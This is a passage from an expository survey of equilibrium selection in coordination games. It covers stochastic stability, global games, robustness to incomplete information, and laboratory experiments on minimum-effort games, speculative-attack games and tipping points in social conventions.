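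The prediction also depends on which mistakes are possible. Kim and Wong showed that adding an action that is never worth taking can change which equilibrium survives. Suppose hunters can also bang a drum. The drummer always loses 1, but a hunter who meets a drummer gets 100 from stag and nothing from hare. If one of ten hare hunters bangs the drum by mistake, each of the others would get 100 from stag and 8 × 6 = 48 from hare, so they all switch to stag. One mistake is now enough to move the group from hare to stag, while moving back still takes four. Weidenholzer showed that local interaction solves this problem too, again in large populations.

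Players who copy others instead of working out a best response can also reach a different equilibrium. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that if people meet at random and imitate whoever did best, the long-run outcome is the equilibrium with the higher payoff. In the stag hunt, two people who try stag by mistake and happen to meet get 8 each, more than anyone else, so the others copy them. The others ignore the risk of meeting a hare hunter because they look only at who did best.

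### How do people actually err?

Bergin and Lipman called for models of where mistakes come from, and experiments can help show what such models should explain. In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks. They found that 96% of choices were best responses to current play, and that people deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more. This supports the logit rule over the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely.

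Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied a large group split into two smaller groups that preferred different equilibria. People again mostly followed their best responses. How often they deviated depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation. This doesn't fit the logit rule, under which only the difference between the two payoffs matters. People also deviated less as the experiment went on.

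*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) reports the error rates from Lim and Neary's experiment. People deviated from their best response 2.25% of the time when it was the action they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it was the action they liked less.

A difference this large could matter a great deal in a small group. Suppose ten of Bergin and Lipman's hunters erred 2.25% of the time when stag was the prevailing choice and 20.85% of the time when hare was. They would leave the stag equilibrium about once in 20,000 rounds, but the hare equilibrium more than once in 1,000. They would spend most of their time hunting stag, even though the standard count of mistakes selects hare. These error rates come from a different game, in which people disagreed about which equilibrium was better, so the calculation only shows that differences as large as those in experiments can be enough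 to change which equilibrium the group mostly plays. It can't show what happens as mistakes vanish, which depends on how fast each error rate shrinks.

People's mistakes may also depend on the range of games they are used to. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2025), Frydman and Nunnari model players who use limited mental resources efficiently, so how precisely they perceive a game depends on which other games they are likely to face. In their experiment, people coordinated more often when payoffs varied over a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to imprecise perception of this kind. This suggests that two groups could make different mistakes in the same game because they had been playing different games before it.

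### Attitudes to risk

People may also depart from the standard best response because they dislike or enjoy risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, model a player who values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) log E[e^(βZ)],

where E means the average over what the opponent might do. If β is positive, the player gives extra weight to high payoffs and is risk-seeking. If β is negative, the player gives extra weight to low payoffs and is risk-averse. At β = 0, the value is just the average payoff.

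In one stag hunt, stag pays 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 if they hunt hare. Hare pays 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if they hunt hare. Someone who cares only about average payoffs (β = 0) hunts stag if more than two-thirds of the others do. The threshold is 2% at β = 2 and 88% at β = −0.5. It equals one half at a β of about 0.28, so in a large population with β above 0.28, equally likely mistakes select the stag equilibrium.

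More generally, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang show that a stronger taste for risk favours the equilibrium with the higher payoff, while stronger risk aversion favours the one whose action has the better worst case. This holds for both equally likely mistakes and the logit rule. If one equilibrium is better in both respects, both rules select it whatever the players' attitude to risk. These results don't answer Bergin and Lipman's objection, because neither rule lets the error rate depend separately on which equilibrium the group is in.

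When players differ in their attitudes to risk, there can be an equilibrium with a lower average payoff than if everyone hunts hare. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with the same payoffs in which 30% of players are risk-seeking, with a threshold of 2%, and 70% are risk-averse, with a threshold of 88%. If the risk-seeking players hunt stag and the others hunt hare, nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag.

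Rare mistakes can keep a population in this split state. With 1,000 players, about 20 mistakes are enough to move the population there from the hare equilibrium and about 120 from the stag equilibrium, but it takes at least 280 to leave. Ellison proved that a state is selected if leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it from any other resting point. So if all mistakes are equally likely, the group spends nearly all its time split between stag and hare, even though every player, whatever their attitude to risk, would prefer everyone to hunt stag.

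## Does private information leave only one equilibrium?

So far, the players have known the cost of joining and known that the others know it. At any known cost between 0 and 9, everybody joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. Now suppose each of the ten players sees only a private estimate of the cost, equal to the true cost plus a small error of their own. This can leave just one equilibrium, however small the errors are. In that equilibrium, each player joins if their own estimate is below 4.5.

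Economists call this kind of game a global game. Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes those payoffs with some noise.

### Closing the gap from both ends

Suppose players initially consider every cost over a very wide range equally likely, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A player whose estimate is x then expects the cost to be x.

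A player whose estimate is below 0 joins even if nobody else does, and one whose estimate is above 9 stays out even if all nine others join. For estimates in between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Take a player whose estimate is exactly 0. Each of the others is equally likely to have a lower or a higher estimate, and those with lower ones join. She therefore expects at least 4.5 others to join, which makes joining clearly worthwhile. It is also worthwhile for players with slightly higher estimates. If everyone with an estimate below k joins, a player with estimate x expects

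9 × Φ((k − x) / (√2 σ))

others to join, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. She is indifferent when this number equals x. If k = 0 and σ = 1, that happens at x = 1.42, so everyone with an estimate below 1.42 joins. Knowing this, players with estimates below 2.33 join too, and so on. The same reasoning works downwards from 9.

| Round of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
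|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players join if their estimate is below | 0 | 1.42 | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| Players stay out if their estimate is above | 9 | 7.58 | 6.67 | 6.04 | 5.60 | 5.29 |

Both rows approach 4.5. If σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the first round reaches only 0.27, so closing the gap takes many more rounds, but the limit is the same.

This is iterated dominance again, applied to rules for acting on an estimate rather than to single actions. Milgrom and Roberts' largest and smallest surviving strategies are here the same rule, "join if the estimate is below 4.5", so there is only one equilibrium.

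### Why the cut-off is 4.5

Suppose everybody joins if their estimate is below k, and Ann's estimate is exactly k. The others who join are those with lower estimates than hers. Because she had no prior idea of the cost, her estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The number of other joiners is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5. Joining gains her 4.5 − k on average, so she is indifferent only if k is 4.5. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, prove that this uniform belief holds for any number of players and any distribution of errors, as long as the errors are independent and identically distributed.

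Ann thinks there is only a 20% chance that four or five of the nine others will join. If each of them decided by a coin toss, the chance would be about half. The chances differ because most of the others probably have lower cost estimates than Ann if hers is too high, and higher ones if hers is too low.

The cut-off of 4.5 applies to a player's estimate of the cost and is the same whatever the actual cost. The threshold in other players' actions still depends on the cost. A player needs four others to act when the cost is 3.5 and seven when it is 6.5.

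If errors are small, nearly everybody joins when the true cost is clearly below 4.5, and almost nobody does when it is clearly above. The group would be better off joining at any cost below 9, so between 4.5 and 9 coordination failure is the only equilibrium outcome. At exactly 4.5, each player's estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off, so the players split at random. The count of mistakes also produced a tie at this cost.

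Players don't have to work through all the rounds of reasoning to behave this way. Morris and Shin point out that players would make the same choice if they simply estimated the cost, treated every level of participation as equally likely, and chose the action that is best on average.

This procedure also works when payoffs don't rise steadily with participation. In an earlier example, a player who joined lost 1 if five or fewer others joined and gained 3 if six or more did. If the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, joining pays 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so small private errors about payoffs select the equilibrium in which everyone joins. The logit rule selected the same equilibrium, but equally likely mistakes selected the one in which no one joins.

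The potential function explains the agreement with the logit rule. When players are identical, the rise in potential from nobody joining to everybody joining is the sum of a player's gains from joining when 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 others join. A player with a uniform belief about how many others join averages the same ten gains, so joining is worthwhile exactly when the potential is higher with everybody in than with nobody in.

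### From two players to many

Carlsson and van Damme proved that when a game with two players and two actions has two strict equilibria, vanishing noise leaves only the risk-dominant one, even if the players have different payoffs. Suppose Ann will act if she is at least 30% sure that Ben will, and Ben will act if he is at least 60% sure that Ann will. Oyama (2024) gives a short proof in *Global Games*, based on what each player believes when their own estimate of the payoffs is at their cut-off. If neither has any prior idea of the payoffs, the probability that Ann then gives to Ben acting and the probability that Ben gives to Ann acting add up to 100%. At the point where both switch, the levels of confidence they need must therefore also add up to 100%. Here they add up to 90%, so both act. If Ben needed to be 80% sure, the total would be 110% and neither would act.

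Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, applied the idea to a government that pegs its exchange rate. Each of many small speculators can pay a fee to bet against the currency. The government gives up the peg if enough of them do, and the number it can withstand rises with the strength of the economy. If everyone knows how strong the economy is, then for a middle range of strengths an attack by everybody succeeds but nobody wants to attack alone. Morris and Shin proved that if speculators have slightly noisy private signals of that strength, the peg falls when the economy is at or below a single critical strength and survives when it is above it.

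Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to each attacker and the fee is 2. When the errors in private information are very small, a speculator at the cut-off considers every share of attackers equally likely. If breaking the peg takes 70% of speculators, the chance of success is 30% and attacking pays 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 on average. If it takes more than 80%, attacking doesn't pay. Raising the fee from 2 to 5 lowers that limit to 50%, so higher trading costs protect more currencies. A model in which both outcomes are equilibria doesn't support this conclusion. The calculation uses a corrected condition because Heinemann found an error in the 1998 paper's version.

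Goldstein and Pauzner did something similar for Diamond and Dybvig's bank, as Morris and Shin's survey explains. In this model, depositors privately estimate how well the bank's investments will do, and waiting is best when returns are very high, whatever the others do. A depositor's incentive to withdraw does not always grow as more others withdraw, but Goldstein and Pauzner still proved that there is only one equilibrium if the errors in the estimates are uniformly distributed.

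In the earlier example, the bank promised 1.25 to anyone who withdrew early, and a quarter of depositors needed to do so. If the others care only about average payments, a uniform belief makes them run whenever the late return R is below about 2.55. The bank had R = 2, so it would fail. If it promised only 1.1, the critical return would fall to about 1.60 and the bank would be safe. More generous insurance against needing money early therefore causes runs at higher returns.

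A similar argument works even when everyone knows all the costs. Suppose people live along a road, and the cost of joining rises gradually from below 0 at one end to above 9 at the other. Joining gives each person 9 times the share of their near neighbours who join. People with costs below 0 join whatever the others do, and their neighbours follow. Joining spreads until it reaches the person whose cost is 4.5, which equals what they get from joining when half of their neighbours join. Morris and Shin show that the mathematics is the same as with private information, with a person's place on the road replacing their estimate. The spread resembles that of hare hunting around Ellison's ring.

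### Does the noise matter?

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions. They assume that a better state of the world makes higher actions more attractive, and that the lowest action is dominant in very bad states and the highest in very good ones. As the noise vanishes, only one combination of strategies survives iterated dominance.

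However, which equilibrium survives can depend on how the errors are distributed. This doesn't happen in two-action games where all players have the same payoffs, but Carlsson found an example in 1989 with three players whose payoffs differ. In a currency model with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose information is more accurate. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that for a given distribution of errors, every suitable family of possible payoffs around the actual game leads to the same selection.

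If a game has a potential with a single highest point, that point is selected whatever the distribution of errors. The game among the ten people who need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others is an example. Suppose everyone's cost also includes a common amount s, which is actually 0 but is seen by each person with a small error. The first three people join and the last two stay out, so only the choices of the middle five remain to be determined.

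Each of the five gets 3 from the people who are sure to join, or 15 altogether. The five form ten pairs. When both people in a pair are at their cut-offs, the probabilities they assign to each other joining add up to one. The five therefore expect a total of 10 more from one another, making 25. Their costs add up to 25.5, so they stay out, and they would join only if everyone's cost fell by more than 0.1. The potential is 1.5 with three members and 1 with eight.

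Private information thus selects the smaller equilibrium, whereas equally likely mistakes selected the larger one. A prediction from one method therefore need not hold under the other.

The method is harder to apply when players act only if few others do. In the crowding version, suppose each person goes to the beach if their private estimate of its value is above a common cut-off. Someone whose estimate is clearly above the cut-off expects the others to go too, so would rather stay at home. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* shows that private information selects one equilibrium if players differ in commonly known ways. In that equilibrium, players who like the beach more have lower cut-offs, so the keenest players go.

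*Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) also allows mixtures of coordinating and anti-coordinating players. Its method selects an equilibrium if each player's action is best even when that player is only moderately confident that all the others will play their part. The condition is harder to meet with more players, because the method then guarantees less confidence.

### When everyone sees the same forecast

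In the argument for a uniform belief, players have no prior idea of the cost. Suppose instead that they all see a public forecast of the cost, with an error whose standard deviation is τ. Each player combines it with their private signal to form a best estimate. In the joining version, Morris and Shin's condition for there to be only one equilibrium at every forecast becomes

81 × (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

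σ can be at most about 0.38 when τ is 1, and at most about 0.1 when τ is 0.5. The accuracy of private signals must therefore increase much faster than that of public signals for the equilibrium to remain unique.

Several equilibria can return if, for example, the forecast is 4.5 and both standard deviations are 1. If everyone joins when their best estimate is below a cut-off just under 9, a player whose estimate is just below the cut-off knows that it is unusually high. Nearly everyone else will have a lower estimate and join, so she joins too. If the cut-off is just above 0, a player whose estimate is slightly above it knows that hers is unusually low. Almost nobody else will join, so she stays out. Both rules are equilibria, as is a cut-off of 4.5.

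Public information can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. If τ is 1 and σ is 0.3, the forecast has a weight of only 8% in a player's best estimate. But raising the forecast from 3 to 6 lowers the best estimate below which players join from about 7.5 to about 1.5. The forecast matters mainly because everyone knows that the others have seen it.

Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets can react strongly to announcements that contain little news. They also describe Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Advertisers of products that people prefer when others buy them, such as computers and beer, paid more per viewer to reach this huge audience, while advertisers of products such as batteries did not.

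Some public information comes from the players' own behaviour. Angeletos and Werning showed in 2006 that market prices can bring back several equilibria, because prices reflect traders' private information and become more accurate as that information does. If a price is always as accurate as a player's private signal, the condition above implies that there are several equilibria at some prices whenever both standard deviations are below about 2.9. Better private information therefore no longer guarantees a single equilibrium.

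Policy can also restore multiple equilibria. A central bank that raises interest rates to deter an attack reveals something about its own strength, and speculators may interpret this in more than one way. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) found several equilibria in such a model. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) finds that learning over time can have the same effect. If a currency peg survives one attack, everyone learns that it was not among the weakest, and there may then be several equilibria that differ in when the next attack comes.

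Prediction is still possible when there are multiple equilibria. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* derives probabilities that hold in every equilibrium of a model with informative policy choices, and that could not be derived if everybody knew the state of the economy. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, show that a single equilibrium can survive "sunspots", public signals unrelated to payoffs. So in these models, shared information undermines uniqueness only if it is about payoffs.

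### Other doubts can select other equilibria

Private errors have such a large effect because they remove common knowledge. Suppose errors are never larger than 0.1 and Ann's estimate is 6. She knows that the cost is at most 6.1 and that nobody else's estimate is above 6.2, so she knows the others are sure the cost is at most 6.3. Each further layer of "she knows that they know" adds 0.2 to this upper bound. The bound stays below 9 for fifteen layers and reaches 9.1 at the sixteenth, so it is not common knowledge that the cost is below 9.

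Weinstein and Yildiz objected in 2007 that if doubts so many layers up can determine what people do, other doubts may lead them to act differently. They considered games in which each action would be dominant for some possible payoffs. They proved that a suitable change in beliefs can make any action that survives iterated dominance the only one that survives, even if the change begins arbitrarily many layers up.

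In an example with a cost of 5.5, level-0 players mistakenly think that joining pays whatever others do, so they join. Level-1 players know that the cost is 5.5 but are sure that all the others are at level 0, so they join too. Players at each higher level are sure that the others are one level below them, so they also join. A level-50 player knows the cost, knows that the others know it, and so on for dozens of layers, but can still conclude only that she should join. If level-0 players instead think that joining never pays, the same reasoning makes everybody stay out. Everybody also stays out in the global game at this cost, but its small errors are just one of many ways to depart slightly from common knowledge.

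Morris and Shin accept that players' common knowledge of how the errors arise is hard to defend as a literal assumption, but they defend it as a manageable way to represent uncertainty about what others believe. Their defence is reasonable when people separately measure the same thing, as speculators might, but less convincing when people mainly doubt one another's rationality or motives.

Another reply is that Weinstein and Yildiz's changes may look small only to a player at a high level. Suppose the beliefs of all ten players come from one shared set of probabilities, and a player at any level above 0 is 90% sure that all the others are one level lower. Whenever such a player is right, nine players are at the level below. Each level must therefore be less than one eighth as common as the level below it, so on average more than seven eighths of the players are at level 0. Those players misjudge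 the payoffs, so for an outside observer the changed game is not close to the original.

### Robustness and monotone potentials

In 1997, Kajii and Morris defined an equilibrium as robust to incomplete information if every game in which payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium in which players almost always act as they do in the original equilibrium. These games can have almost any pattern of private information, as long as players derive their beliefs from the same prior probabilities.

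For an equilibrium to be robust, it is sufficient that the minimum probabilities players must assign to all the others playing their part add up to at most 100%. In the joining version, a player who fears that nobody else may join needs to be at least c/9 sure that all nine others will. For ten players, these probabilities add up to 10c/9, so the condition proves that everyone joining is robust when the cost c is at most 0.9. It doesn't settle whether this holds at higher costs.

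Ui used the potential function to prove a much stronger result, that a combination of actions is robust if it alone maximises the potential. In the joining version, the potential is 45 − 10c when everybody joins and 0 when nobody does, so everybody joining is robust when the cost c is below 4.5, and nobody joining is robust when it is above 4.5.

Many games have no exact potential, because it must rise by exactly as much as a player gains from switching. A monotone potential has to meet a weaker requirement. For the equilibrium in which everyone joins, it is a function V of all the players' choices with two properties:

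- V is higher when everyone joins than at any other combination of choices.
- For each player there is a positive constant such that, whatever the others do, V never rises by more when the player joins than the constant times the player's own gain.

If a player's beliefs about the others imply that joining would raise V on average, the player must also gain from joining. The same conditions, with joining and staying out swapped, apply to the equilibrium in which nobody joins.

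For example, suppose the cost of joining is 3.5 and half of the players get 2 instead of 1 from every other player who joins. If m others join, these players now gain 2m − 3.5 from joining, which is never less than m − 3.5. The original potential no longer matches everyone's gains, but when a player joins, it never rises by more than that player's gain, and it is still highest when everybody joins. It is therefore a monotone potential for the new game, and everyone joining is robust.

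Morris and Ui showed in 2005 that an equilibrium of a game of complements is robust if it maximises a monotone potential. Oyama and Takahashi proved the converse in 2020 for such games with two actions, apart from exceptional payoffs. If an equilibrium in these games doesn't maximise any monotone potential, some pattern of private information that almost never changes the payoffs can prevent players from playing it. Some games of complements have no robust equilibrium. Carlsson's three-player example is one, because the equilibrium selected there depends on the distribution of errors, and a robust equilibrium would be selected whatever the distribution.

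*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends the test to games in which players already have private information. An analyst may know roughly what players believe but not how their signals are related. Morris and Ui prove that if such a game has complements and a potential, and a single equilibrium maximises the potential on average, that equilibrium is robust.

This removes one limitation of the original argument, which needs some possible costs at which joining or staying out is dominant. If everybody knows that the cost is between 1 and 8, the reasoning cannot start from either end, and "always join" and "never join" are both equilibria whatever the private errors. Morris and Ui study a two-player game with no dominant actions. In its robust equilibrium, both players always choose the risk-dominant action, as in an ordinary global game.

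Without complements, there may be no robust equilibrium of the usual kind. In another of Morris and Ui's examples, two players each get 1 if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so every pair of choices pays 1/2 on average. But small changes in information can lead the players to match in the first state and differ in the second every time. The two players' signals together reveal the state, although each signal alone reveals almost nothing about it. An analyst who considered only independent choices would miss this outcome.

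## What do groups do in experiments?

Theories based on rare mistakes and theories based on private information can select different equilibria of the same game, so theory alone can't settle which one a group will play. In a laboratory, researchers choose the payoffs, so they know in advance which outcomes are equilibria and which equilibrium each theory selects, and can then watch what people do.

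### When the lowest effort counts

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether groups find the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each step of effort above the group's lowest costs a player 10 cents and earns nothing. If everyone chooses the same effort, a player who drops one step saves 10 cents but loses 20. Any common effort is therefore an equilibrium, as in Bryant's model. If all choose 7, each gets $1.30 a round, and if all choose 1, each gets $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

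Players couldn't talk, and after each round they learned the lowest effort in their group. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that efforts in groups of 14 to 16 people varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of players were choosing effort 1.

The players had understood the game. When the researchers removed the cost of effort, 84% of players chose effort 7 immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. When the researchers restored the cost, 84% dropped to effort 1 within five rounds.

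Hysteresis did not keep the groups at effort 7, even though everyone choosing 7 was still an equilibrium. Only 96% had chosen it. If each of fifteen people chooses 7 with a probability of 96%, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them chooses less, and that chance is enough to make 7 a mistake for the rest.

When the same two people stayed together, 90% of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds. With the same payoffs but a new partner every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend.

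The payoffs explain much of this. Going one step higher costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else goes at least as high, so a player gains on average only if the chance of that is more than 50%. In a pair, the player needs to be just over 50% sure of the one other person's choice, while in a group of fifteen whose members decide independently, the player needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen.

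Private information and rare mistakes both select the lowest effort in large groups. Suppose everyone in a group of n people chooses between two neighbouring efforts, and a player thinks the number of others choosing the higher one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The chance that all the others choose it is then 1/n, which is below 50% in groups of more than two. With rare mistakes, one person's error can move a large group down one effort level, but nearly everyone has to err to move it up.

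In a pair, 1/n is 50% and neither effort has the advantage, which fits the drift among players who kept changing partners. This tie doesn't explain why fixed pairs did so well. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs, unlike those in the other groups, may have chosen high efforts partly to influence their partner's later choices.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines the results of several studies of this game. The table shows the lowest effort in the fifth round.

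| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Starting points made no difference in the large groups, but they determined where groups ended up in another game that Van Huyck and colleagues tried a year later. Players in groups of nine earned the most by choosing close to the group's median effort, and everyone earned more when the median was higher. If all nine chose 7, each got $1.30, and if all chose 4, each got $1.00. According to Crawford, with three minor exceptions the groups converged completely within five or ten rounds, always to the median of their own first round.

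The two games have similar equilibria but differ in how many people it takes to upset them. A single person can lower the minimum, but it takes five out of nine to move the median. This agrees with the earlier calculations of how long mistakes take to move a group.

### Growing a group slowly

Many large organisations outside the laboratory coordinate well, and Weber suspected this was because they had started small. He compared groups that ended up with twelve members, using the same game but with every payoff reduced by 40 cents, so that a player who chose 7 could lose money.

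Five groups had twelve members from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all of them. Twelve other groups began as pairs and grew, almost always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everybody knew. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round. When the nine groups reached full size, their lowest efforts were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. In the other three, newcomers did not know what had happened in earlier rounds, and the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the groups had eight members.

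Growth therefore helped only when newcomers knew the group's history, and even then not always. The evidence comes from few groups, and if each counts as one observation, chance would produce so large a gap between the grown groups and the five fixed ones almost one time in ten. But three of the grown groups had a lowest effort of 7 in at least one round, which no group that started with twelve members ever did.

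A shared history can also lower a group's effort. In one session, the lowest effort fell by one each time somebody joined. Several members came to expect this and lowered their own effort in advance, which made the lowest effort fall again.

In another experiment, Weber put a participant in charge of each group's growth. All four managers added people too fast, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two started over, added people more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

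Talking helps large groups less reliably than it helped the pairs in Charness's experiment. Weber cites studies in which large groups struggled with this game even when they could communicate. He also cites two studies in which different incentives improved coordination among seven or eight players.

### Public and private information

In the minimum-effort game, the safest action is also the one that private information selects, so the results can't show which criterion people were following. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) uses a game in which the two actions differ. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with fifteen students.

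Players chose between A, which paid a guaranteed 20 or 50 points, and B, which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number from 10 to 90. In most sessions, the number of people B needed was (80 − Y)/4, rounded up, so when Y was higher, B paid more and needed fewer people. For example, B needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

In thirteen sessions, everybody saw Y. If the certain payoff was 20, then for any Y between 20 and 76 it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose A and also an equilibrium for everyone to choose B. In the other twelve sessions, each player saw only a private estimate of Y that could be up to 10 points too high or too low, which left a single equilibrium with a cut-off for choosing B.

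The cut-off comes from the uniform belief described earlier. Suppose A pays 20 for certain and Y is 44, so that B pays only if at least nine people choose it. A player who thinks the number of others choosing B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14 puts probability 7/15 on at least eight of them choosing it. B is then worth 44 × 7/15 ≈ 20.5 on average, slightly more than the 20 from A. If Y were slightly lower, B would need ten people and be worth less than A.

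The table compares the predictions with the average value of Y above which B succeeded.

| | Certain payoff 20 | Certain payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Prediction for the private estimates used | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Prediction as private errors vanish | 44 | 64 |
| Observed with private estimates | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed when all saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

Players behaved much the same whether Y was public or private, even though a public Y allows many equilibria, including some without a cut-off. About 92% of the time, players without earlier experience of the game made choices that fitted a sensible cut-off. Cut-offs varied from group to group by about the same amount in both conditions, whereas they should have varied more with public information if it had made groups less predictable. Within a group, public information made the outcome easier to predict.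 A single value of Y cleanly separated failure from success in 24 of 26 cases with public information but in only 9 of 24 with private information.

Heinemann and colleagues found that global-game theory predicted the direction of effects better than their size. As predicted, cut-offs rose when the certain payoff rose and when B needed more people. But with a certain payoff of 50, players were much bolder than predicted, and their choices were closer to what was best for the group. Private estimates raised the cut-off by about 2.5 points, although the theory implies they should lower it, because less accurate private information should make risky action more likely.

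The private estimates also left players unsure of the threshold, because an error of 10 points in Y changes the number of people needed for B to succeed by two or three. This uncertainty made them slightly more cautious but didn't stop them from coordinating.

Players chose roughly as if each thought every other player would choose B with probability two-thirds. This belief gives cut-offs of 40 and 52. In the joining version, a player with this belief would expect six others to join, and so would join at any cost below 6 instead of 4.5. However, Heinemann and colleagues fitted this probability to their data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

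Earlier play also affected the cut-offs. When the certain payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a payoff of 50 had cut-offs about five points lower than groups that began with 20. Their members may have trusted the group more after seeing it succeed with a small margin. The global-game prediction depends only on the current payoffs and information, so it can't explain this difference.

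Morris and Shin recommended that players choose the best response to a uniform belief about how many others will act, a rule of thumb they derived from global-game theory. When players have different payoffs, this rule no longer matches the global-game equilibrium. Heinemann (2024) later tested this case in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* and found that the rule predicted individual choices better than the equilibrium did.

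### Can a quarter of a group change its convention?

A tipping point is hard to measure outside the laboratory because researchers can't vary the size of a minority while holding everything else fixed. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did so in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, using 194 people recruited online. There were ten groups of 20 to 30 members, including the researchers' confederates.

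In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Members saw only their partner's answer, didn't know how big the group was and earned nothing for group-wide agreement. Still, every group soon settled on one name. The confederates then all switched to a different name and used it until the end.

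The confederates were committed players who made up less than 25% of five groups and 25% to 31% of the other five. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. A majority adopted it in each of the other five groups. Adoption was 72% to 100% where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and 100% where they made up 31%. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between the new name failing to spread and spreading.

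The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Earlier simulations had suggested that 10% might be enough, while observational studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%.

A quarter could be enough because people see only a few partners, not the whole group. The two names were worth the same, so the new one is a best response only if at least half of one's partners use it. In a small sample, that can happen even when most of the group uses the old name.

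In Centola and colleagues' model, each person chooses the name that their partners used most often in their last M encounters. Suppose 25% of the group are committed to the new name and nobody else uses it yet. If M is 12, there is a 1.4% chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve partners used the new name. Anyone this happens to switches, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. If the committed minority is large enough, people who switch by chance lead others to switch before they themselves switch back.

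A longer memory averages out these accidents. If M is 100 and 25% are committed, the chance that most of a person's remembered partners used the new name is less than one in ten million. When 40% are committed, the chance is between 1% and 2%, similar to that for 25% with the shorter memory. In simulations, the tipping point is just over 10% when M is 4, about 24% when M is 12 and 40% when M is 100. Centola and colleagues therefore stress that 25% is not a universal value.

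They estimated the memory length, M, from earlier experiments on the same website, but the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) show that the model predicts about 80% of choices with any M above ten. The choices therefore set a minimum for M without determining its exact value, and a much longer memory would have implied a higher tipping point.

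The sharpness of the tipping point also depends on how long people interact. In the model, it is sharp, at 24.2%, when groups have a thousand or more people and each person has a thousand encounters. The experiments lasted about 45 rounds on average. Over that time, in groups the size of those in the experiments, a minority anywhere between 20% and 30% might succeed or fail. The results from the ten groups therefore show clearly that a tipping point exists, but only roughly where it is.

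The tipping point also depends on how much people value each convention. If the new name is worth twice as much as the old one, fewer than 10% of people need to be committed to it. If the old name is worth twice as much, a committed minority can still win in the model. Older simulations gave a low tipping point because their players picked at random among the names they had heard instead of choosing the most common one.

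Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with language models as players in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Small committed minorities overturned established conventions in these groups too. Their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) confirms this result.

### Norms that have outlived their use

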